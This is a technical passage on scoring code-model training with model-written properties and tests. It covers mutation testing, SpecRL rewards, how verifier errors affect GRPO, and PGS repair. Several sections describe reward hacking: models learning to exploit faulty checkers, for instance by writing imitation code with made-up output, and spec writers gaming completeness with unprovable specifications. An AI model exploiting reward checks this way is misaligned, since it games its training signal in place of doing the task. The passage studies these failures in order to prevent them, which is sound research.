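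Li and colleagues compared the tools on 82 functions for which every tool had produced a passing test. A separate program made 695 mutants of these functions. PROBE with Qwen3-80B killed 77.99% of the mutants, compared with 68.20% for the same model without PROBE. The 9.79% gain in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. The strongest competitor, GPT-5 with related code added to its prompt, killed 73.09%, 4.9 points less than PROBE. Running PROBE with Qwen3-80B cost $35, compared with $12 for the model alone.

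The wrong programs seem to provide much of the benefit. Without them, the mutation score fell by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the model. Without the search for related functions, it fell by 4.2 to 6.8 points.

In one comparison, the function `mark_ends` labeled each item in a sequence with two flags, one for whether it was first and one for whether it was last. An injected bug marked every item as last. A model working alone checked the number of items and the first item's "first" flag, and missed the bug. PROBE caught it by requiring that exactly two flags be set to true across the whole sequence. But a program that swapped the two flags would still pass PROBE's check.

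Three doctoral students judged 20 tests from each of four tools. They found all the properties sound and the code free of defects in 19 of PROBE's tests, 20 of Claude Code's, 14 from GPT-5 with related code and 13 from DeepSeek-V3.2. PROBE's one failure came from ambiguous documentation for an internal SymPy function that compares how fast two expressions grow. The documentation says that the function returns "<" if *a* < *b*. PROBE asserted that a lower power of *x* must always rank below a higher one, but the function puts all positive powers of *x* in the same class. With only 20 tests, PROBE's true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

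The researchers also used PROBE with a smaller Qwen model to look for bugs in 21 Python libraries and modules. They submitted 56 reports after checking them by hand, and developers confirmed 45 as previously unknown bugs and fixed 32.

Using this method for a reward would require two changes. PROBE tests every tightened property on an existing function. A new task has no such function, so known input-output pairs would have to replace it. The published algorithm also does not check that the validator's program is wrong. Suppose the `factorize` task allows any order and the validator returns the factors in descending order. The planner would then add a sorting rule, and a reference that happens to sort its output would pass that rule. To prevent this, the validator should have to provide an input for which its program's output violates the specification.

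### Training the model that writes the properties

The share of wrong answers that a property rejects can also serve as a training reward for its writer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, did this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A model receives a finished program and writes its specification, along with the hints that the verifier needs. Its reward has four parts:

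$$r = 0.05\,[\text{readable}] + 0.15\,[\text{compiles}] + 0.30\,[\text{verifies}] + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs}}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the model receives each part of the reward only if it has received all the earlier parts. The verifier therefore has to prove that the specification is true of the program before the model is rewarded for the specification's strength. The reward is zero for specifications such as `ensures true`, which accepts every output, and `requires false`, which excludes every input. It is also zero if the model alters the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

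One example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the wrong output is 99. A specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires that no element be larger than the result rejects only the 3, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Adding that the result must be an element of the array also excludes 14 and 100, which raises the reward to 0.875. The remaining 0.125 requires a rule for the empty array.

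Huang and colleagues trained four small Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with groups of eight, then tested them on 232 longer programs from a different source. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters and eight attempts per program, the share of programs with a verified specification rose from 11.2% to 16.8%. Completeness, the share of wrong outputs rejected, rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The paper's headline gains of 50% and 26% are relative, and the absolute results remain low. GPT-5.1 reached 22.8% and 26.3% on the same measures.

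A comparison with a simpler reward supports the graded design. The simpler reward gave the final 0.50 only if the specification was provably at least as strong as a reference. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's completeness fell slightly below its level before reinforcement learning. For one method that searches a list for an item by name, the reference specification rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A specification that rejected 5 received the full simpler reward, which left no incentive to improve further. The model trained with SpecRL wrote one that rejected all 8.

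The verification requirement was essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, completeness rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that verified fell from 4.4% to below the 1.7% it achieved before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected wrong outputs, whether or not those specifications were true or provable.

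Even the full method's completeness figure includes specifications that did not verify. In single attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had completeness of 24.3%, but only 10.4% of its specifications verified, so at least 13.9 of the 24.3 points came from unverified specifications. Those specifications may be true but hard to prove, or they may be false.

*MIST-RL* (2026) uses mutation to train a model that writes ordinary unit tests, so the approach is not limited to formal specifications. But Python has no equivalent of Dafny's verifier, so a trainer would have to reject false properties by testing them on correct programs with random inputs. This check is weaker, and a model trained against it might learn to write properties that are false only on rare inputs. SpecRL also treats the existing program as correct, so it teaches a model to describe what the code does, including any faults.

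### The cost of tightening

Adding an assertion can only shrink the set of outputs a test accepts. Completeness therefore stays the same or rises, while correctness stays the same or falls.

Misu and colleagues saw the drawback when they gave three coding agents access to the four Spec-Harness scores. Each agent could already run the verifier and had ten tool calls per task. The table shows results for 120 Java tasks from the harder of two benchmarks. "Adequate" means verified, with correctness and completeness of at least 0.75 on test data the agent had not seen. VeriAct is the researchers' own agent.

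| Agent | Verified without scores | Verified with scores | Adequate without scores | Adequate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

Only Codex's gain in adequate specifications was statistically significant on these tasks. All three agents produced fewer verified specifications, partly because a stronger claim is harder to prove. Across both benchmarks, Claude Code submitted 37 specifications that met the target for correctness and completeness but failed verification.

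Someone who looked only at verification would conclude that the scores had made the agents worse, but completeness alone would not reveal the loss. Both correctness and completeness also matter when choosing a model to write properties. On *POSTCONDBENCH*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5, but GPT-5 wrote more that were both correct and complete. A trainer should therefore report correctness and completeness for the same tasks, along with the share of tasks on which the properties do well on both.

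The wrong programs used for the final measurement should also be new. If someone has tightened a property against ten wrong programs, the fact that it rejects those ten is little evidence that it will reject an eleventh. Checking a property's correctness requires new, independently written programs too.

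## Scoring programs, and what a wrong property does to the score

Some false and weak properties will get past the checks described in the last two sections. How much harm they do depends partly on the scoring rule, which turns a program's test results into one number.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

Suppose a task has *m* properties and *n* stored inputs. Let *s<sub>jk</sub>* be 1 if the program satisfies property *j* on input *k*, and 0 otherwise. Three simple scores are

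$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{j,k} s_{jk} \qquad R_{\text{properties}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \prod_k s_{jk} \qquad R_{\text{inputs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \prod_j s_{jk}$$

*R*<sub>all</sub> is the all-or-nothing reward used so far. *R*<sub>properties</sub> is the share of properties that hold on all inputs, and *R*<sub>inputs</sub> is the share of inputs on which all properties hold. *R*<sub>all</sub> takes the least computation because a run can stop at the first failure. Computing *R*<sub>inputs</sub> requires a result for every input, but Hypothesis normally stops soon after it finds a counterexample, so the trainer has to loop over the stored inputs instead.

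Partial credit is attractive on hard tasks because it can still rank the programs when all eight in a group fail, whereas all-or-nothing scoring then gives no training signal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ranking helps in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems with example tests, using either an all-or-nothing reward or the share of tests passed. They trained one of the models with two different algorithms, which made four comparisons in total. Partial credit changed the share of new problems solved at the first attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points. It lowered the share solved within 16 attempts in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

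The trouble seems to be how partial credit ranks programs. Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which every program in the group had failed at least one test, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 judge how close each program was to a correct solution. In 57.4% of these tasks, partial credit gave a positive advantage to a program with an unhelpful approach and a negative one to a program that needed only a small repair. One unhelpful program multiplied all the numbers in a grid into a single huge product, and passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the larger grids.

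Partial credit can also hide a rare bug. Suppose a group of eight `factorize` programs has four that are correct, three that use < instead of ≤, and one that returns [*N*]. On the whole numbers from 2 to 10,000, the wrong comparison makes only 3% of the answers wrong. Under the complete property, scoring by share of inputs gives the correct programs an advantage of +0.42 and the three with the wrong comparison +0.32, because the program that returns [*N*] lowers the average so much. All-or-nothing scoring gives the correct programs +1 and those three −1.

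These arguments for all-or-nothing scoring apply when the tests are right. Properties written by a model are sometimes wrong, which is a separate reason for leniency. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) argues that synthetic tests inevitably contain errors, so the reward should tolerate some of them.

### One group of eight programs

A small example shows the effects and limits of leniency. A group contains three correct `factorize` programs, three that drop repeated factors and two that return [*N*]. Under the complete property, the three correct programs score 1 and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so each correct program has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375/0.484 = −0.77.

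Suppose the model writing the properties misreads "prime factors" and produces a hallucinated invariant that the list contains each prime divisor of *N* exactly once. Only the programs that drop repeats satisfy this on every input. The table gives the advantages under different properties and scores, with every whole number from 2 to 10,000 as an input. When the score is the share of properties a program satisfies, the complete property counts as three.

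| Properties | Score | Correct (3) | Drops repeats (3) | Returns [*N*] (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All or nothing | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Sorted, product *N* | All or nothing | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| False invariant | All or nothing | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Complete and false invariant | All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | Share of inputs | +1.08 | −0.08 | −1.50 |
| False invariant | Share of inputs | −0.08 | +1.08 | −1.50 |
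| Complete and false invariant | Share of inputs | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Complete and false invariant | Share of properties | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The weak property, "sorted, product *N*", rewards returning [*N*] as much as factorising. The false invariant is worse, because it trains the model to drop repeats and discourages correct code. When the trainer adds it to the complete property, no program can pass, since a list of primes with product 12 has to repeat the 2. The model then learns nothing from the task, which is much less harmful than learning to drop repeats. Strong true properties can therefore limit the damage from a false one to a wasted task, but weak ones may not. If the others required only that the list be sorted and all its elements prime, programs that drop repeats would pass everything and still get +1.29.

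Scoring by share of inputs reduces the false invariant's penalty on correct code. Correct code satisfies the invariant on every number without a repeated prime factor, which is 61% of this range, so its advantage rises from −0.77 to −0.08. But the penalty for the real bug shrinks just as much. Under the complete property, programs that drop repeated factors are also right on 61% of inputs, and their advantage also rises from −0.77 to −0.08. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a correct program that breaks a false property from a faulty program that breaks a true one. The 61% also depends on the generator. If it drew only numbers with a repeated prime factor, correct code would fail the false invariant on every input.

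### Adding example tests

Adding a trusted example test makes up for the weak property but not for the false invariant. If a program must also pass `factorize(12) == [2, 2, 3]`, the weak property works as well as the complete one on this group, because both kinds of wrong program fail the example. With the false invariant, all eight programs get 0, because the correct ones fail the invariant and the others fail the example. The earlier check against known input-output pairs would catch this invariant before training.

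Another option is to let the trusted tests decide the main result and let the generated tests adjust it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use the score

$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j$$

where *O* is +1 if the program succeeds on the trusted outcome and −1 if it fails, and each *S<sub>j</sub>* is a vote of +1 or −1. For code, the votes come from unit tests that another model writes. With λ = 1, their default, unanimous votes can cancel the trusted result exactly. In the group above, with the example test as *O* and the false invariant as the only vote, the correct programs and those that drop repeats would tie at 0. With λ = 0.5, the correct programs would get an advantage of +1.12 and the ones that drop repeats −0.16.

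A program that passes the trusted tests then always scores higher than one that fails them, regardless of its results on the properties. But if the trusted tests are weak and a wrong program passes them, the properties can't lower its score below that of a program that fails them. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the test writer stayed fixed and only 28% to 44% of its tests were correct, depending on the benchmark. The code model's accuracy on the benchmark LiveBench still rose from 31.3% to 38.8%, although most of that gain may have come from the trusted outcomes.

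### The expected reward gap

Let *a* be the false-accept rate among wrong programs and *b* the false-reject rate among correct ones. A correct program's expected reward is 1 − *b*, and a wrong program's is *a*. The difference is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. In the group of eight under all-or-nothing scoring, the complete property has *J* = 1. "Sorted, product *N*" accepts two of the five wrong programs, so *J* = 0.6. The false invariant accepts three of the five wrong programs and rejects every correct one, so *J* = 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6. Requiring both the complete property and the false invariant gives *J* = 0.

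Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what *J* does in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the expected difference in advantage *J*/σ. For "sorted, product *N*" that is 0.6/0.484 = 1.24, which matches the table: the correct programs have +0.77 and the five wrong ones average −0.46. If *w* is the share of the model's programs that are wrong and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their theory

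$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Wrong programs become rarer if *J* is positive and more common if it is negative. If *J* is 0, the reward doesn't push the model either way.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the true verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

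| False accepts | False rejects | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

False accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same *J*, probably because most of this model's programs were wrong. In that case, false accepts add many undeserved passes to a group, so a deserved pass stands out less. False rejects make passes rare, so each one that remains gets a large advantage. With 13% of programs correct and groups of eight, the expected difference in advantage is about 0.75 for the row with only false rejects and 0.60 for the row with only false accepts. By the same reasoning, false rejects should do more harm when most of a model's programs are correct.

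The theory also predicts that noise with a positive *J* only delays learning, so the model eventually does as well as it would with perfect rewards. The runs were too short to confirm this. The prediction fails if the trainer adds the common penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty and the weakened reward then balance at a lower accuracy.

### Why fixed errors are worse than random ones

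In these experiments, chance decided each wrong verdict separately. A false property gives the same wrong verdict every time the task comes up.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models can tolerate a lot of random error in test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. In the least harmful setting, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of programs. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average validation score late in training stayed within 1 point of a run without reversals, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. Reversing results separately for each program did more harm, lowering the best validation score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%.

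The whole-group result makes sense because reversing all the rewards in a group only changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p* each time, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one. At *p* = 0.2, every task still pushes the model in the right direction on average, at 60% strength. If the rewards are instead permanently reversed on 20% of tasks, the average over all tasks is still 60%, but one task in five pushes the model the wrong way every time, and further training reinforces the error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at each visit to a task, and say their experiments do not model a checker's persistent blind spots.

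Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that stay fixed. They trained a model on mathematics problems with answer keys that included the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses, but at least 16% of their supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang also corrected human mistakes in 372 of 600 database-query tasks. Models trained on the original tasks were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These studies differ in models, tasks and kinds of error, so they don't show exactly how much worse a fixed error is.

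A larger group doesn't average a fixed error away either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group, using about 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers. At that correlation, eight answers give only as much information about errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent answers would. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems. A false property can make the errors perfectly correlated, as when all three correct programs above fail together.

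### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

Whether a fixed error spreads depends on what the model has to do to benefit from it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums and deliberately rewarded certain wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The false-accept rate at the start did not predict the result. A checker that accepted answers slightly off in either direction did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

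Two measurements explained the outcomes better: how often the rewarded behaviour appears before training, and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs with this behaviour would get from a perfect checker. Common behaviours with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the group of eight, three programs drop repeats, and this behaviour has a conditional advantage of −0.77, so the false invariant rewards the kind of behaviour that led to collapse. Unlike the word triggers, it also rejects the correct programs.

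A mistake in one task's properties probably affects only what the trained model learns about that task. A mistake that the property-writing model repeats across many tasks is more dangerous. If it wrongly forbids duplicates in hundreds of tasks, the trained model can learn to remove duplicates everywhere.

Fixed false accepts can also be fairly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or roughly a hundred extra tests per task. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, and the data made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. The rate of false accepts did not grow during training, and the untrained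 models already made the same mistakes.

That is reassuring about weak properties, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, but it is little evidence about false ones. MBPP's weak tests mostly still reward correct programs, so *J* stays positive on most tasks, while a false invariant can make it negative. Model-written tests may tend towards false properties, the more dangerous error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites one audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models had written to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. The review also concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, although 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

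### How errors compound

If each property has an independent 10% chance of being false, 59% of tasks with five properties have no false one. Under all-or-nothing scoring, correct code may go unrewarded on the other 41%. To keep 95% of tasks free of false properties, the rate per property would have to be about 1%. Mistakes are probably not independent, since an ambiguous problem statement can make several properties false at once. If mistakes always occurred together, 90% of tasks would have no false properties.

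Adding properties therefore has a cost even when each one catches more bugs. Suppose each property independently accepts 40% of wrong programs, and a false property rejects every correct program. With *k* properties,

$$J = 0.9^k - 0.4^k$$

With these rates, *J* is 0.50 for one property, 0.67 for three, 0.58 for five and 0.35 for ten, so three properties are better than ten. If the trainer could reduce the share of false properties to 1%, *J* for ten properties would be 0.90.

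### Dropping, voting and weighting

The simplest remedy is to drop any property that every candidate program fails. This takes almost no extra compute because the trainer has already run the tests. But it would miss the false invariant, which three of the eight programs satisfy. It would also remove good properties from hard tasks. If 5% of a model's programs are correct, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct program, and every program in such a group may fail the same true property. Dropping that property then rewards whichever wrong programs pass the remaining ones. With 100 programs per task, the chance of having no correct one falls to 0.6%, but the trainer has to generate and run all 100.

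Looking for properties that no single program satisfies together is more informative. In the group of eight, some programs satisfy the product check and some satisfy the false invariant, but none satisfies both. Either the two properties conflict or the task is hard, and checking them on an input such as 12 quickly shows which.

A majority vote can outweigh an occasional false property. If two models write the complete property and a third writes the false invariant, requiring programs to pass all three would fail every program, while a majority vote gives the correct programs +1.29 again. If each model is wrong on 10% of tasks independently, at least two of the three are wrong on 2.8%. Voting triples the compute needed to write and run the tests, and it fails when the models misread the task in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided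 about as much information as two independent votes.

More votes also help only if the votes are better than useless. Wang and colleagues prove that a good result almost always outscores a bad one, given enough independent votes, only if the vote's accuracy on good results and its accuracy on bad results add up to more than 1. That is the same condition as *J* > 0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give a bound for choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let α be the share of tests that are unsound, and let δ be the smallest share of tests that are sound and expose any given wrong program. With *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

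$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

provided that δ is greater than α. With eight programs and 10% unsound tests, 62 tests are enough to guarantee an error below 5% if half of the tests expose each wrong program. If only 20% do, the guarantee takes 989. These are cautious upper limits, and fewer tests will often do, but mistakes that the tests share break the assumption of independence.

A trainer can also weight each property by its measured reliability. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) reward a model for tests whose results have high mutual information with program correctness, as judged by trusted tests. Mutual information is 0 for a test that every program passes or every program fails. In the group of eight, counting each program as right or wrong, "sorted, product *N*" provides 0.35 bits. The false invariant also provides 0.35 bits,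 because failing it is a sign that a program is correct. They therefore set the reward to 0 unless better programs tend to pass the test. Using the same measure as a weight would remove the false invariant and keep the weak property.

This requires trusted tests for every task, and a trainer who has those could use them to reward programs directly. A version that needs fewer trusted tests would measure reliability on a sample of tasks and weight each writer or kind of property by its average. But an average doesn't show which tasks have false properties. Algorithms that correct rewards for a known error rate have the same weakness. Zhu and Kang tried five improved training methods, including one such correction, on data with half of the answer keys wrong, and none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

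### Keeping some trusted tests

Trusted tests can help even if they cover only some tasks. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps mostly solved the problem when accuracy had only levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the model usually kept the behaviour that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. A model can combine a word like "Certainly" with a correct answer, but a program cannot both drop repeated factors and keep them.

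The trainer should also keep some tasks with trusted tests out of training, because the training reward alone cannot show whether programs are improving. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, give an example with ordinary unit tests. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge and repair them. Between the first and sixth rounds, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, it fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, slightly below the untrained model's rate. The researchers attribute the decline to the additional training objectives rather than faulty tests, but a trainer watching only the reward would have missed it whatever the cause.

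A change of 2.5 points on 164 problems could be due to chance, and Batjargal and Tomuro ran each experiment only once. For a model that solves about 80% of problems, measuring accuracy to within 3 points takes roughly 700 problems. Each problem needs reliable tests, which is the main drawback of this safeguard.

The same problems can show why the reward and the accuracy have diverged. If the trainer has the usual model write properties for them too, every program gets both a property verdict and a trusted verdict, and comparing the two gives the false-accept and false-reject rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a checker's error rate can change as the model does. A rising false-accept rate suggests the model is learning to exploit weak properties, while a rising false-reject rate suggests it has begun to write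 correct programs that the properties wrongly forbid.

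## What happened when code was judged, repaired or trained with properties

Property verdicts are easiest to compare with trusted verdicts on finished programs. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues and on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes this comparison using a method called X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for HumanEval and for MBPP+, a version of MBPP with a larger, private test suite. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed a property-based test that a model had written. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed the private tests still failed a property-based test.

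Some of these failures may come from false properties or invalid inputs. Holloway and colleagues audited failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Example tests cannot catch such a bug if their expected outputs come from the same reference. The abstract does not break down the other 74% into faulty programs and false properties, which someone building a reward would most want to know.

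On MBPP+, the false-reject rate for programs that passed the private tests is at most 7.4%, even if every failure among them was a false reject. That is low compared with the random error rates in Rad and colleagues' training runs, but fixed errors are worse than random ones. If false properties caused all the rejections, correct code might never earn credit on about one task in 14. The figures don't provide a false-accept rate, since they cover only programs that passed the tests.

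Holloway and colleagues also checked for self-bias, since a model that misreads a task may repeat the misreading in its properties. They used a round-robin, which tests every model's programs against every model's properties and gives nine pairings for three models. If self-bias mattered, programs would fail less often when the same model had written the property. They conclude that self-bias does not explain their failure rates. But a round-robin cannot reveal a misreading that all the models share, and the correlated errors in the previous section suggest that such misreadings are common.

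*From Prompts to Properties* (2025) made a similar comparison with two much older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, on MBPP and HumanEval. Between 30% and 32% of their programs satisfied the properties only partially, and another 18% to 23% failed outright. These rates are not comparable with X-PBT's because they cover all the programs, not just those that passed unit tests. The extracted properties also omitted 9% to 13% of the constraints.

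### Repairing programs with PGS

A repair tool uses a property's verdict to change a program, which brings it a step closer to training. The best-documented example is the Property-Generated Solver of He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*. One model, the generator, writes the program, and another, the tester, looks for faults. They can be two copies of the same model. The procedure is as follows:

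1. The generator writes a program from the problem statement.
2. The tester proposes five properties and turns them into code.
3. PGS checks the properties against the public tests, the few input-output pairs that come with the problem, and discards any property that contradicts them.
4. The tester writes 64 varied inputs. PGS uses a language model for this because He and colleagues consider random inputs too shallow.
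5. PGS inserts the property checks into the program as assertions and runs it on the public tests and the new inputs.
6. From all the inputs that violate a property, PGS picks the one with the fewest tokens. It sends the generator this input, the program's output and the violated property.
7. The generator revises the program. The cycle repeats until the program passes everything or the generator has made five attempts.

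The final program then counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The table gives the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming-contest problems, averaged over five runs. "Best other method" is the best of the repair and selection methods He and colleagues ran for comparison. The last column shows PGS's gain over no repair divided by the best other method's gain.

| Model | No repair | Best other method | PGS | Ratio of gains |
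|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.1% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 1.3 |

The abstract of *PGS* claims a bug-fix rate 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging-based methods. The fix rate here is the gain divided by the share of problems the model failed at first, so the last column is also the ratio of fix rates. That ratio is below 1.4 for most models on this benchmark. Methods without properties achieve 62% to 82% of PGS's gain. On SWE-bench, where models repair bugs in real software projects, PGS added 2.1 to 4.7 points to the results of a standard agent.

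### Properties, extra inputs or better feedback?

PGS differs from its competitors in several ways at once, so the overall gain doesn't show what the properties contribute. He and colleagues added the components one at a time for the distilled R1 model on LiveCodeBench:

| Setup | Solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% | |
| Report the shortest failing input | 67.2% | +2.8 |
| Add properties | 68.5% | +1.3 |
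| Filter the properties on public tests | 71.6% | +3.1 |
| Allow repeated repairs | 76.5% | +4.9 |

The properties and their filter together account for 4.4 of the 12.1 points. Repeated attempts account for slightly more, but they also use the properties, and adding the components in a different order might change how much each contributes. The filter added more than twice as many points as the unfiltered properties, which fits the earlier evidence on how often models write false properties.

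He and colleagues label the 64.4% starting point as feedback from an ordinary failing test, but 64.4% is also the model's score with no repair. If the starting point involved no repair, the 2.8-point gain for the shortest input includes the benefit of getting any feedback at all.

A cleaner experiment held the failure constant. The researchers gave the model one chance to repair each program that had failed a public test. They showed it either the input with the expected and actual outputs, or the same failure described as a broken property. The share of hard LiveCodeBench problems solved rose from 28.1% to 32.0% with the input and outputs, and to 36.2% with the property. The model saw no extra inputs, so the description itself must have helped. This is encouraging for repair, but a pass-or-fail reward doesn't include the description.

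The length of the failing input mattered less, and it mattered mainly on contest problems. Averaged over three models, choosing the shortest input instead of the longest raised the gain from 9.1 to 13.2 points on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 7.2 to 7.6 on MBPP.

The effect of the 64 extra inputs is harder to isolate because PGS also added properties to judge the outputs. Among HumanEval problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 first failed, feedback from public tests alone fixed 23.1%, PGS fixed 53.8%, and feedback from the hidden tests fixed 76.9%. Without a property or a trusted answer, an extra input can expose only a crash or a timeout, so the inputs and properties probably work best together.

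He and colleagues also tried different models as testers. The distilled R1 model scored 76.5% on LiveCodeBench when it tested its own programs, and still reached 74.9% when the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder tested them. A different tester should have raised the score if shared misreadings were the main obstacle. As in X-PBT, there is little sign of self-bias, although the weaker tester's other mistakes could have hidden a small benefit from using a different model.

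### What the same checks would do as a reward

Another breakdown of the LiveCodeBench results gives a rough idea of how the PGS checks would score programs. Its final solve rate is 74.5% instead of 76.5%, and He and colleagues do not explain the difference. Before repair, 64.4% of programs passed, 25.3% gave wrong answers, and the other 10.3% presumably crashed or ran out of time. Inserting the property checks left the pass rate unchanged but cut silent wrong answers to 12.6%, because the other wrong programs now failed an assertion.

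A reward that used these checks and also gave 0 for crashes and timeouts would have accepted 12.6 of every 35.6 wrong programs, a false-accept rate of 35%. With no visible false rejects, *J* would be about 0.65. By the theory in the previous section, such a reward would still push the model in the right direction.

The estimate is probably too favourable, because a false property that happens to fail on a wrong program counts as a success in this breakdown. One of the paper's case studies seems to be an example. The task gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the lowest cost of making all its characters equal. Each operation flips every character from the start up to position *i*, or from *i* to the end, at a cost that depends on *i*. The candidate program tracks two running costs, `cost0` and `cost1`, and the tester's assertion that both must be finite failed on the string "0011".

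When traced by hand, the printed program correctly returns 2 for "0011". Its method always leaves one of the two costs infinite, and it ignores that one when it takes the minimum. The actual bug is a miscounted flip cost, which makes the program return 2 instead of 1 for "001". A version with the right costs and without an unnecessary final adjustment would be correct on every input but would still fail the assertion.

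The feedback still led the generator to revise its approach and write a shorter, correct program. In repair, a false alarm can prompt a useful revision, and the hidden tests check only the final program. Used as a reward, the same assertion would penalise a correct program for a harmless design detail.

The filter on public tests could not have removed this assertion, because `cost0` is a variable in the candidate program and does not appear in the known outputs. The tester could refer to it only because the PGS prompt shows it the candidate. The assertion also could not score a whole group of programs, since most others for the task have no variable of that name. A trainer who wants to reuse the method should keep the filter but hide the candidate from the tester and restrict the properties to inputs and outputs.

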